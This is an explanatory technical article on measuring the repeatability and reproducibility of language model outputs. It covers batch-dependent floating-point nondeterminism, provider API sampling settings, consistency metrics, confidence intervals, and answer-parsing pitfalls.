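# Measuring the output consistency of language models across providers and deployment environments

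## Why the same prompt can return different text

The output consistency of a language model is the degree to which it returns the same output each time it is given the same prompt. Consistency is separate from accuracy, since a model can repeatedly return the same wrong answer. Software teams measure consistency to find out whether a product will keep behaving as it did in testing. Researchers measure it because the more a benchmark score varies between identical runs, the larger a difference between models must be before they can trust it. Many companies sell access to the same freely downloadable models, so customers can also compare outputs to check whether two companies deliver the same thing.

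Some of the variation comes from deliberate randomness, but the text can still vary after the user switches that randomness off.

### Tokens, temperature and seeds

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are usually between one character and one word long. According to *Advanced usage*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, a rule of thumb is that an English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, and "ChatGPT is great!" is six tokens.

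To produce the next token, the model takes the prompt plus everything it has generated so far and computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. One such computation is a forward pass. A formula then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, which the user can often set. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

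Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens with logits 2 and 1. At temperature 1, the higher-scoring token has a 73% chance of being chosen. A University of New Mexico guide gives 0.2 and 1.4 as examples of low and high temperatures. At 0.2 the chance rises to 99.3%, and at 1.4 it falls to 67%. Two related settings, top_k and top_p, limit which tokens can be chosen. Top_k keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and top_p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

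At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead uses greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. A user who wants randomness that can be repeated can fix the seed, the starting number that determines the computer's "random" draws, so that every run uses the same draws. Neither method reliably returns identical text in practice, though both should in theory.

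### From the request to the hardware

A request usually passes through several pieces of software before the model generates any text. The user's program calls a client library, which formats the request. The request may then go through a router, a service such as OpenRouter that forwards requests to many companies, before reaching a provider, the company that runs the model. The provider's inference engine (software such as vLLM, SGLang or llama.cpp) loads the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, and generates text on GPUs or other chips. An endpoint is one provider's address for one named model. The environment is everything besides the weights and the prompt that can affect the output, including the hardware, inference engine, settings, server load and provider. A run is one execution of one prompt under one stated configuration.

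Any of these layers can change a request without notifying anyone. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) describes a bug in Agno, a library for building AI agents, that lasted until May 2026. When a user set the temperature to 0 for Anthropic's Claude models, the code treated it as unset because Python counts zero as false. The request then ran at the default temperature, near 1.0. Routers can also discard a setting deliberately. Anthropic's own interface returns an error if a request to Claude Sonnet 5 sets a non-default temperature, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says the router ignores the setting instead, so the request succeeds at a temperature the user did not ask for.

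### Three questions

It is easy to run together three questions that need different experiments.

- Does one environment repeat itself? Repeatability is agreement between runs in the same environment.
- Do two environments agree? Reproducibility is agreement between runs in different environments, for instance the same open model on two providers' servers.
- Has one endpoint changed over time? Drift is a change in an endpoint's behavior between one date and another.

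Repeatability has to be measured first, because comparisons between providers and over time depend on it. If an endpoint splits evenly between two answers to a question, two runs on it will disagree half the time. A tester who sends one request to that endpoint and one to an identical endpoint at another provider will also see disagreement half the time, and may wrongly conclude that the providers differ. Someone looking for drift can make the same mistake by comparing one run from March with one from April.

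Output can drift even when the model stays the same. On June 22, 2026, OpenRouter began passing the reasoning effort setting to Claude 4.6 and newer models, having previously ignored it. This setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. An identical request sent on June 21 and June 23 could therefore return output at two different effort levels from the same weights.

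### Why greedy decoding can still vary

The fullest account of the problem is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. It starts with how computers add numbers.

Computers store most non-integer numbers in floating-point form: a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. With three significant digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, because there is no room for the remaining 3.4. Rounding of this kind makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic,

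(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0, but 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1.

In the first line, the 0.1 is lost when the computer adds it to a number twenty-one digits long. In the second, the two huge numbers cancel before the computer adds the 0.1. The effect also occurs with less extreme values. Thinking Machines took eight numbers that sum to exactly zero, the largest of which is 1, and added them in 10,000 random orders. They got 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

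A forward pass consists largely of long sums, and rounding can make each total depend on the order in which the computer adds the numbers. If it adds the same numbers in the same order, it makes the same rounding errors and gets the same total, so rounding causes results to vary only when something changes the order.

Concurrency does not explain the variation in a typical forward pass of a language model, although engineers used to say it did. A GPU splits its work among many cores that run at once and finish in an unpredictable order. That order can affect a sum only if the program uses an atomic add, in which each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The forward pass does not need atomic adds and typically contains none. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two 2,048-by-2,048 matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got results that were identical to the last bit, even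 though the test used floating-point numbers and a great deal of concurrency. He and colleagues note that not every implementation of matrix multiplication repeats exactly, and they leave out sums that the system spreads across several chips.

The same prompt can return different text because of the batch it is processed in. Inference engines process many users' requests together, since one pass over a large batch takes much less GPU time than many separate passes. The small GPU programs that carry out each operation, called kernels, add numbers in an order that depends on the batch size.

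To run faster, a kernel may change the order in which it adds numbers when the batch size changes. RMSNorm, a routine step in a forward pass, rescales a list of numbers for each token, which requires adding up their squares. When the batch holds many lists, the kernel can assign each one to a single core, which adds the squares from beginning to end. When the batch holds only a few, this would leave most cores idle, so an efficient kernel splits each list among several cores and then combines their partial sums. Adding a hundred numbers in one sequence can round differently from adding them as five groups of twenty.

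Matrix multiplication has the same problem. Its fast kernels also switch to different chip instructions for small batches, and those instructions may add numbers in a different order. Attention, the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens, is the most difficult of the three because the order of addition can also depend on how the engine splits a long prompt and how much of the prompt it has already processed and stored.

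A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's numerical result does not depend on which other requests the kernel processes with it. Most kernels are not batch-invariant. Thinking Machines showed this by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a block of 2,048 rows. The results for that row should be mathematically identical, but they differed by as much as 1,669.25. This gap is far larger than those inside a working language model because the example adds products of up to a million that largely cancel. Each calculation is perfectly repeatable, so the gap is the same every time the script runs on a given machine and does not come from randomness.

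The number of requests in a batch varies with server load, which depends on how many other people are using the endpoint at that moment. Even if the forward pass is deterministic, so that exactly the same requests in the same batches produce exactly the same output, a user can still get different output for the same prompt because they have no control over the other requests. The other users' text does not leak into the answer; their requests only change the order of some additions. This happens on CPUs and Google's TPU chips as well as GPUs. Kernels that keep the same order of additions at every batch size remove this source of variation but are somewhat slower.

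These tiny rounding differences usually don't change the text. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9, a change in the fifth decimal place won't displace it. Occasionally, two tokens are nearly tied, say at 0.41003 and 0.41001, and a change of that size can reverse their order. Greedy decoding always picks the more likely token, so the two runs then continue from different text and can diverge further even without more rounding differences. In Thinking Machines' own test, 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which some continued with "Queens, New York" and others with "New York City".

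Long outputs are therefore more likely to differ between runs than short ones. As a rough illustration, suppose each token independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing between two runs. A ten-token answer would then differ about 1% of the time, and a thousand-token answer about 63% of the time ($1 - 0.999^{1000}$). In real outputs, near-ties cluster where the text could continue equally well in two ways, so the chance varies from token to token.

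Rounding differences can change the output even when the seed is fixed. One common sampling method lays the token probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number, and picks the token whose segment contains that number. The seed fixes the random number, but rounding differences shift the boundaries between segments, so a number close to a boundary can fall in a different token's segment.

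### What an API user can fix

Users who run an open model on their own machine can choose the inference engine, the hardware and the batch size. With a commercial endpoint, they can fix the prompt, the model version, the maximum length and whichever other settings the provider accepts, though providers have been accepting fewer of those other settings.

OpenAI's Chat Completions interface accepts a seed and can return a system fingerprint, a code for the configuration of the servers behind the endpoint. OpenAI offers "(mostly) deterministic" outputs to callers who keep the seed and all other parameters the same. OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* explains that the fingerprint changes when the caller changes the request parameters or when OpenAI updates the numerical configuration of its infrastructure, which may happen a few times a year. It adds that responses have a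 small chance of differing even when the seed, parameters and fingerprint all match. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and its *reproducible output* describes some variability as "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match. Batch effects would explain this variability, since a code for the server's configuration would not normally reflect how busy the server was.

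The seed and temperature controls may not last. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reported that the company's newer Responses interface had no seed and that the one in Chat Completions was labeled deprecated. In another thread, *Lack of determinisim even with temp 0 and fixed seed*, a user reported that the fingerprint came back empty. These reports come from customers, not OpenAI, whose documentation still described both the seed and the fingerprint in June 2026. Temperature can still be set on at least some of OpenAI's recent models when reasoning is off. For *Dating the Model* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 at temperature 0 with reasoning disabled in December 2025.

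Anthropic has been removing the sampling controls from its models. In 2025 it still documented a temperature between 0 and 1, with a default of 1, and warned that results would not be fully deterministic even at 0. On Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, and on the later Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, any non-default temperature, top_p or top_k returns an error. Anthropic notes that these parameters can also return an error on Haiku 5.5. For the company's newest model, its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave all three out. *Create a Message*, the reference page for Anthropic's main interface, no longer lists them. It lists no seed either, and its sample response contains no fingerprint. The omission of the three settings looks deliberate, since Crosley's *Anthropic Python SDK 1.0 Migration* reports that version 1.0 of Anthropic's Python library also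 dropped them. Some older models remain an exception. In November 2026 Anthropic was still describing how Claude Sonnet 4.6 handles requests with a non-default temperature.

Users of these newer Claude models cannot request greedy decoding, so differences between runs mix ordinary sampling with numerical effects, and no setting separates the two. A repeatability figure from such an endpoint is therefore not comparable with one measured elsewhere at temperature 0.

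Anthropic does let callers set the effort level, speed mode, service tier and the region in which the model runs. These are worth setting explicitly where the model allows it, because defaults can change between models. The default effort level is high on Claude Opus 5 and medium on Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. A team that relies on the default and changes only the model name would therefore also lower the effort level.

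### What stays hidden

Callers of a commercial endpoint cannot see the batch size at the time of their request. They usually cannot see the chip, the inference engine and its version, or the numerical precision used either.

The provider may also add text that the user didn't write. For example, some systems insert the current date into the system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's message. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on questions whose answers did not depend on the date. They used dates from 2024 and changed nothing else in the prompt. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, a model's scores on its best and worst dates differed by 7.75 percentage points on average, and by 14 points for the largest model in the study. No date was consistently good or bad across models, which suggests that the date acts as noise.

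The gap between the best and worst dates in a year overstates the difference between two ordinary days. The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is a fairer measure. For Llama 3.1 8B on the multiple-choice test MMLU, it was 0.78% across dates, 0.61% across batch sizes, 0.52% across numerical precisions and 0.48% across GPU models. The paper concludes that the date matters more than the other three factors. The date does have the highest figure here, but the margin is modest, and the figures for precision and GPU model are based on only three settings each.

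The week-long test of GPT-5.1 is closer to what an API customer faces, because there OpenAI inserts the date on its own servers. Accuracy varied by up to 4 points from day to day, while two repetitions on the same day always gave the same score, though their text may still have differed. A week of data cannot rule out that OpenAI changed something else between days. Whatever the cause, a tester who checked repeatability only on a single afternoon would have missed the variation.

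Even with a complete record of the settings, nobody outside Anthropic can repeat a measurement after the company retires the model, because requests to it then fail. For publicly released models, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* guarantees at least 60 days' notice before retirement.

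## Counting identical outputs

The simplest test of repeatability is to run one prompt several times in the same environment and count how many outputs are identical, character for character. This comparison, called exact match, works on any text and requires no judgment about meaning. However, five common ways of turning the counts into a percentage can give very different figures for the same outputs.

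### Five rates from the same counts

Suppose $N$ runs of a prompt produce $K$ distinct outputs, and output $v$ appears $n_v$ times. The last column of the table gives each rate for ten runs in which one output appears seven times, another twice and a third once.

| Rate | Formula for one prompt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 1 if $K = 1$, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Modal share | $\max_v n_v / N$ | 70% |
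| Pairwise match rate | $\sum_v n_v(n_v-1) / [N(N-1)]$ | 48.9% |
| Reference match rate | $(n_r-1)/(N-1)$, where $n_r$ is the count of the reference run's output | 66.7%, 11.1% or 0 |
| Distinct-output fraction | $K/N$ | 30% |

The $N$ runs on a single prompt either all agree or they don't, so the unanimity rate is the percentage of prompts on which they all agree. Testers usually calculate the other rates for each prompt and then average them.

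The modal share is the share of runs that give the most common output. With $N$ runs, it cannot fall below $1/N$, so five runs that all differ still score 20%. The pairwise match rate is the chance that two different runs, picked at random, agree. If ten runs give one output seven times, another twice and a third once, then 7 × 6 + 2 × 1 = 44 of the 90 ordered pairs match, a rate of about 49%.

The reference match rate is the share of runs that agree with one designated output. When the reference is itself one of the runs, the formula leaves out its match with itself. In the example, the rate is 66.7% if the tester chooses one of the seven identical runs as the reference and zero if the tester chooses the run that matches no other. Testers therefore have to state how they chose the reference, as Khatchadourian (2026) points out in *Replayable Financial Agents*. Averaging over all ten possible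 choices gives 48.9%, which equals the pairwise match rate.

The distinct-output fraction runs the other way, since a lower figure means more agreement.

The most useful rate depends on how the outputs are used. The pairwise match rate describes how often someone who asks a question twice gets identical answers. A bank that must be able to reproduce every past decision needs unanimity, or a match with the archived output. The modal share matters for a system that runs each prompt several times and takes the most common answer.

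### One name for several measures

Researchers report most of these rates, and some others, as "consistency". *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) measures consistency across runs with a unanimity rate, the share of prompts on which a model returned the same answer all five times. The rate was 43% over all the models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also uses five runs per prompt but defines consistency as the modal share. A model whose answers split four to one on every prompt would score 0% by the first definition and 80% by the second.

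Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, count a model as consistent on a multiple-choice question if at least nine of ten runs choose the same option. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) averages over pairs of runs, as the pairwise match rate does, but scores each pair by how much its two sets of items overlap, so a pair can match partially.

Another variant corrects for chance. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) measures consistency over ten runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from shuffling the answers among all the prompts. GPT-5.4-mini had an alpha of 0.600 on one survey question, a value that can correspond to a pairwise match rate well above 60%. For example, if 90% of all answers to a yes-or-no question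 are yes, two answers picked at random from the whole dataset would agree 82% of the time, and an alpha of 0.6 would correspond to a match rate of about 93%.

The choice of rate can easily change a published figure by ten points. In *DFAH-Bench* (2026), Khatchadourian tested whether AI agents repeat their decisions on invented financial cases. Gemini 2.0 Flash handled 100 cases three times each and had a "decision agreement" of 93.7%, which is a modal share. All three runs agreed on 81 cases, so the unanimity rate was 81%. The 93.7% figure is possible only if the other 19 cases all split two to one, which gives a pairwise match rate of 87.3%. *Replayable Financial Agents*, which draws on some of the same records, reports unanimity instead.

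The same abbreviation can also refer to different measures. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), Atil, Aykent and colleagues use TAR@N, short for total agreement rate, to mean the unanimity rate over *N* runs. In *DFAH-Bench*, TAR stands for tool-path agreement and is a modal share. Comparing two consistency figures therefore requires knowing the formula and number of runs used for each.

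### A thousand runs of one prompt

Thinking Machines used greedy decoding to run the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

Unanimity is 0 and the modal share is 7.8%. The reference match rate is at most 7.7%, which it reaches when the reference is the most common text. The distinct-output fraction is 8%, which makes the outputs look much more consistent than they are.

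The exact pairwise match rate depends on how often each of the other 79 texts appeared, but the published counts set limits on it. It is lowest, at 1.6%, if the remaining 922 runs were spread as evenly as possible, with 11 or 12 runs per text. It is highest, at 7.2%, if the runs were as concentrated as the counts allow, with 11 texts appearing 78 times each, one appearing 74 times, and 68 appearing once. Two people who sent this prompt would therefore rarely have received the same full answer.

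Yet all 1,000 runs agreed for the first 102 tokens. At token 103 they split 992 to eight, with the larger group choosing "Queens, New York". A tester who had stopped every output at 102 tokens would have reported perfect repeatability. Stopping one token later would have given a modal share of 99.2%, a pairwise match rate of 98.4% and a unanimity of 0. Most of the variation came after that token, since the eight runs can account for at most eight of the 80 distinct texts, and the other 72 or more came from runs that had agreed on Queens.

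Thinking Machines then repeated the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, and all 1,000 outputs were identical. Since the model and prompt had not changed, the variation in the original test came from the arithmetic of batching. But the experiment used only one prompt, so the 80 distinct texts it first produced are weak evidence of how often outputs would vary for other prompts.

### How the number of runs changes the score

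Each extra run is another chance for disagreement, so a unanimity rate falls as the number of runs rises, even if the system stays the same. Khatchadourian gives the example of a prompt that returns one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. If the runs are independent, the probability that $k$ of them all agree is

$$0.9^k + 0.1^k.$$

This is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. The other rates respond differently, as the expected values for the same prompt show:

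| Runs | Unanimity | Modal share | Pairwise match rate | Distinct-output fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 91% | 82% | 42% |
| 8 | 43% | 90% | 82% | 20% |
| 16 | 19% | 90% | 82% | 11% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 90% | 82% | 2% |

Only the pairwise match rate has the same expected value at every number of runs, which makes it the easiest to compare between studies. With few runs, the modal share overstates the consistency of a model that is evenly divided, although it looks almost as stable here. If two answers are equally likely, the expected modal share is 75% with three runs and 62% with ten, and it falls slowly toward the true figure of 50% as runs are added.

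The distinct-output fraction is the least comparable measure because its denominator is the number of runs. The Feynman test scored 8% with 1,000 runs, but ten of those runs picked at random would contain at least 6.7 distinct texts on average, a fraction of at least 67%. Pinhanez and colleagues require nine matches out of ten, which is less strict than requiring all ten to match. A prompt that produces one output 90% of the time and another 10% of the time would pass their rule 74% of the time, but all ten runs would match only 35% of the time.

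The same effect can distort comparisons within a single table. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests three models on three types of GPU, using greedy decoding and three seeds. It counts a problem as divergent across GPUs if any two GPUs give different outputs at any seed, so each problem has nine chances to diverge. For runs on the same GPU, it instead reports the share of individual pairs that differ. These pairs are repeats of the same run, because greedy decoding ignores the seed.

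For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B on GSM8K, the divergence rate is 88.9% across GPUs and 19.1% on the same GPU. Changing the GPU may well matter more than repeating a run, but part of this gap comes from the counting rule, which counts a problem as divergent if its outputs differ on any pair of GPUs. Cooper and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that such a problem is not reproducible for a user, and they note that the rate per pair is always lower. A test over more environments is stricter still. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, which make 66 pairs.

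Unanimity rates based on different numbers of runs can still be put on the same footing if the studies publish their counts. The expected unanimity for a random subset of $k$ runs is

$$U_k = \frac{\sum_v \binom{n_v}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}},$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ items from $n$. For the ten runs that split seven, two and one, it is 29.2% for three runs and 48.9% for two. The figure for two runs is the pairwise match rate, which is simply unanimity at the smallest possible number of runs.

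### How output length changes the score

Longer outputs, as already shown, are more likely to differ. If two runs split with probability $p$ at each token, the chance that they still match after $L$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^L.$$

If two outputs have a one-in-a-thousand chance of diverging at each token, the rate used earlier, 90% of pairs still match after 100 tokens and 37% after 1,000. A model that writes short answers can therefore score higher than one that writes long answers, even if it is no more stable per token.

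Cooper and colleagues checked this formula against real outputs. They measured how often the two leading tokens were nearly tied and how much a change of GPU shifted the gap between them. They used these measurements to estimate the probability of splitting at each token, and from that predicted how many problems would diverge. Across 18 combinations of model, benchmark and numerical method in which some outputs diverged, the median ratio of the predicted to the measured rate was 1.5. This is a close fit given that the measured rates ranged from 0.08% to 100%, though the predictions tended to be too high. One likely reason is that near-ties are concentrated in certain problems. An output with several near-ties can diverge only once, so this concentration leaves more outputs matching than if the near-ties were spread evenly.

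Atil and colleagues found the same tendency in hosted models. Over ten runs per question at temperature 0, models and tasks with longer outputs had lower agreement in both the full text and the extracted answer. They suggest that companies could limit output length to make a model more stable. This is a correlation across tasks, and tasks that need long answers may also be less stable for other reasons.

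The share of outputs that match therefore depends on the length limit. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (Van den Bosch, 2026) tested speculative decoding, in which a program that needs little compute drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all at once. The output should be the same as with ordinary greedy decoding. Of 2,700 outputs, each only 100 tokens long, 94.0% matched the ordinary output exactly. If matching outputs continued to diverge at the same rate, about 54% would still match at 1,000 tokens.

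### Formatting and edit distance

An exact match fails if a single character differs. A trailing space, an extra line break, a curly quotation mark in place of a straight one, or bold type around a number is enough. Atil and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question correctly in every run and still have a raw unanimity rate of 0.

A person will hardly notice an extra line break, but it may cause an error in a program that expects a fixed format. So it makes sense to report the raw rate even when the tester mainly cares about the content.

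The tester can then calculate a second rate after canonicalization, which means rewriting outputs into a standard form before comparing them. In JSON, a common format for structured data, the order of the named fields and the spaces between them usually carry no meaning, so they can be standardized. Khatchadourian removes such formatting differences from the agents' records but keeps the order of lists and the distinction between, for example, a number and a piece of text. Canonicalization can also remove real differences. If a tester keeps adding rules until the outputs match, the rate will rise without the model becoming more repeatable. Testers should therefore fix the rules before seeing the results and publish both together.

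Edit distance is a measure of how much two texts differ. The Levenshtein distance, $ED$, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, a study of financial workflows, divide it by the length of the longer text:

$$d = \frac{ED}{\max(\ell_1, \ell_2)}$$

Here $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the numbers of characters in the two texts. The result is 0 for identical texts and at most 1.

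Two answers can disagree despite a low distance. "The answer is 42." and "The answer is 47." differ in one character out of 17, a distance of 0.06. "The answer is 42." and "42" give the same answer but have a distance of 0.88. Distance is more useful for distinguishing small edits from largely different texts. In one condition of the financial study, 9 of 16 outputs were identical and the mean distance was 0.311. In another, 15 of 16 were identical and the mean was 0.044. If the identical outputs count as zero in those means, the others had an average distance of about 0.7 in both conditions, so they were largely different texts.

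Some testers treat two outputs as matching if their distance is below a small tolerance. Output A may then match B, and B may match C, while A and C are too far apart to match. When this happens, there is no clear way to count the distinct outputs or identify the most common one, which is a problem for most of the rates above. The pairwise and reference match rates still work because they only compare two outputs at a time.

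### Confidence intervals

If 16 out of 16 runs match a reference, the observed rate is 100%, but the true rate could be lower. The usual textbook interval for a proportion $\hat p$ from $n$ runs is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}.$$

When $\hat p$ is 1, the margin of error is zero, so the formula wrongly implies there is no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such intervals for small tests for this reason. The problem is especially common in repeatability tests, where many results are at or near 100%.

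The Wilson interval avoids it. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses it because some of its rates are near 0% or 100%. If $m$ of $n$ runs match, the limits are

$$\frac{1}{n+z^2}\left(m + \frac{z^2}{2} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{m(n-m)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}\right),$$

with $z$ = 1.96 for 95% confidence. When every run matches, the lower limit simplifies to $n/(n + 3.84)$. For 16 out of 16 it is 80.6%, so a perfect result is compatible with a system that deviates almost one time in five. For 2 out of 16, the observed rate is 12.5% and the interval runs from 3.5% to 36.0%. Khatchadourian and Franco report both of these intervals, though some of their intermediate ones do not fit the formula. For 9 out of 16 they give a lower limit of 35.3%, and the formula gives 33.2%.

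The Clopper–Pearson interval is also reasonable and slightly more cautious, with a lower limit of 79.4% for 16 out of 16. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods for small evaluations and found that the Wilson interval and a similar Bayesian interval did best on yes-or-no data.

Ruling out rare deviations takes many runs. If a system deviates 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no deviation in $n$ independent runs is $0.99^n$. This falls below 5% at 299 runs, so a tester needs about 300 clean runs, meaning runs without a deviation, to exclude a deviation rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Excluding a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives the approximate rate that can be excluded. By this rule, the 1,000 identical Feynman outputs with batch-invariant kernels would exclude a deviation rate above 0.3%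 for that prompt on that server. The two-sided 95% Wilson interval is stricter, and its lower limit for the rate of identical outputs reaches 99% only after 381 clean runs.

These formulas are for runs compared with a fixed reference, so they do not apply directly to a pairwise match rate. Sixteen runs make 120 pairs, but each run appears in 15 of them, so one run that differs from all the others produces 15 mismatches. Entering 120 as $n$ would therefore make the interval far too narrow.

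### Runs that are not independent

The formulas also assume that runs are independent, which is rarely true when a test covers several prompts. Only some prompts lead to a near-tie between two tokens, so mismatches tend to come from the same few prompts.

In the speculative decoding test, for example, Van den Bosch ran each of 300 prompts nine times, with three drafting programs and three draft lengths. The 161 mismatches came from 45 prompts. When a prompt's output diverged from the reference, it did so at the same position and to the same token whichever drafting program was running. The reference match rate was 94.0%, but all nine outputs matched the reference on only 255 prompts, or 85%.

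Treating the 2,700 outputs as independent gives a Wilson interval of 93.1% to 94.9%. If the prompts are the independent units, the published counts imply an interval at least 1.8 times as wide.

A cluster bootstrap accounts for this. The tester randomly draws prompts from the test set with replacement, keeping all of each prompt's runs together, until the sample has as many prompts as the original set. The tester then recalculates the rate, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms* resampled whole experimental conditions this way 2,000 times. Its intervals for individual models were a median of 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals, and its interval for all the models together was 7.6 times as wide.

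Runs also cluster in time, because the server load that affects greedy outputs may hardly change during a short test. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) reports that every repeat in an unchanged serving context was bit-identical, but that changing the batch shape at reduced numerical precision altered all three generated texts within the first several tokens. A hundred matching runs within one minute may therefore amount to a single observation of the endpoint under one load.

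Even repeating a whole test can miss this kind of variation. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), only 100 of 180 pairs of greedy outputs were identical. Yet when the researchers repeated one part of the experiment, all 80 sequences of agent steps matched the originals, even with a different GPU driver and CUDA version. The paper suggests that the output may depend on a prompt's position in the test rather than on chance. If so, repeating the prompts in the same order would reproduce the same differences and make the system look perfectly repeatable.

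Spreading runs over several hours or days and changing the order of the prompts expose more of the variation users would encounter. Longer test periods can also introduce variation from other sources. For example, the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the date, and Cooper and colleagues found that tests running past midnight could show divergence of up to 37.6% between GPUs where there would otherwise have been none. They fixed the date for all their reported results, and a tester interested only in numerical effects should do the same. A tester who wants to know what customers will see over a month should leave the date as the provider sets it and treat each day as a cluster.

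### More prompts or more runs

A tester with 1,000 runs available could run one prompt 1,000 times, 100 prompts ten times each, or 500 prompts twice each. More runs per prompt show more accurately how those prompts behave and can reveal rare outputs, while more prompts show how widespread variation is across the kind of work they represent. The Feynman experiment used all its runs on a single prompt, so it describes that prompt in detail.

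For a benchmark score, the trade-off has a simple formula. If a test has $n$ prompts with $R$ runs each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right),$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between prompts, since some are harder than others, and $\mu_w$ is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. Adding runs reduces only the $\mu_w$ term. Even with infinitely many runs, the variance can fall by a factor of no more than $1 + \mu_w/\sigma_b^2$.

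Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this limit for code generation, using 16 models, 99 programming problems, two prompt versions and five runs of each combination. The median limit across models was 1.34, so unlimited repetition would make the confidence interval only 14% narrower for a typical model, and 23% narrower for the most variable one. Treating all the runs as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems. For the same 99 problems, that interval was about twice as wide as necessary, because it included differences in difficulty that do not matter if the problems never change.

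The best number of runs per prompt also depends on cost. Zhou and Wen derive it as

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_w\, c_p}{\sigma_b^2\, c_g}},$$

where $c_p$ is the cost of adding a problem and $c_g$ the cost of one run. With their median ratio of 0.34 between the two variances, a new problem that costs 100 times as much as a run would justify about six runs per problem. If the two cost the same, one run would be enough.

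These figures are for accuracy, but the same reasoning applies to repeatability, except that a repeatability test needs at least two runs per prompt to observe any agreement. If the aim is to estimate the average pairwise match rate over a broad range of prompts, and new prompts take almost no effort to write, two runs on each of many prompts will usually give a more precise figure than many runs on a few. A company that sends a model the same 20 prompts every day doesn't need an estimate for a wider range, so it is better off running those 20 as many times as it can afford.

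## Comparing extracted answers and numbers

Two outputs can differ in every sentence and still give the same final answer, such as option B. When only the answer matters, testers extract it from each output and compare the answers instead of the full texts. Unanimity, the pairwise match rate and the other rates for identical outputs work the same way on extracted answers. But the parser, the program that extracts the answers, makes mistakes, and these can raise or lower the score without any change in the model.

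### From text to answer

A typical parser first looks for the likely answer, such as the words after "Answer:" or the last number in the text. It then converts what it finds to a standard form, or returns an empty value if it finds nothing.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, saved one set of outputs from Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems and scored it with three parsers. Taking the last number in each output gave 90.37% accuracy. Taking only a number after the marker "####" gave 87.87%, and a looser search for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%. Such differences can change model rankings. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* reports that some models rose by 200 places or more after the company replaced the leaderboard's math parser. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports that a pattern-matching parser ranked Gemma-3-27B above Qwen-3-32B on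 MMLU, but human graders reversed the order.

Parsing errors can make matching answers look different in a repeatability test, or different answers look the same. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar et al., 2025) examines a widely used script for scoring math problems in eleven languages. The script deletes commas and treats periods as decimal points, so it reads 2.000, which can mean two thousand in French, as 2. If one run wrote 2.000 to mean two thousand, the script would count it as different from 2000 in another run and the same as 2. Adapting the script to French number formats raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points.

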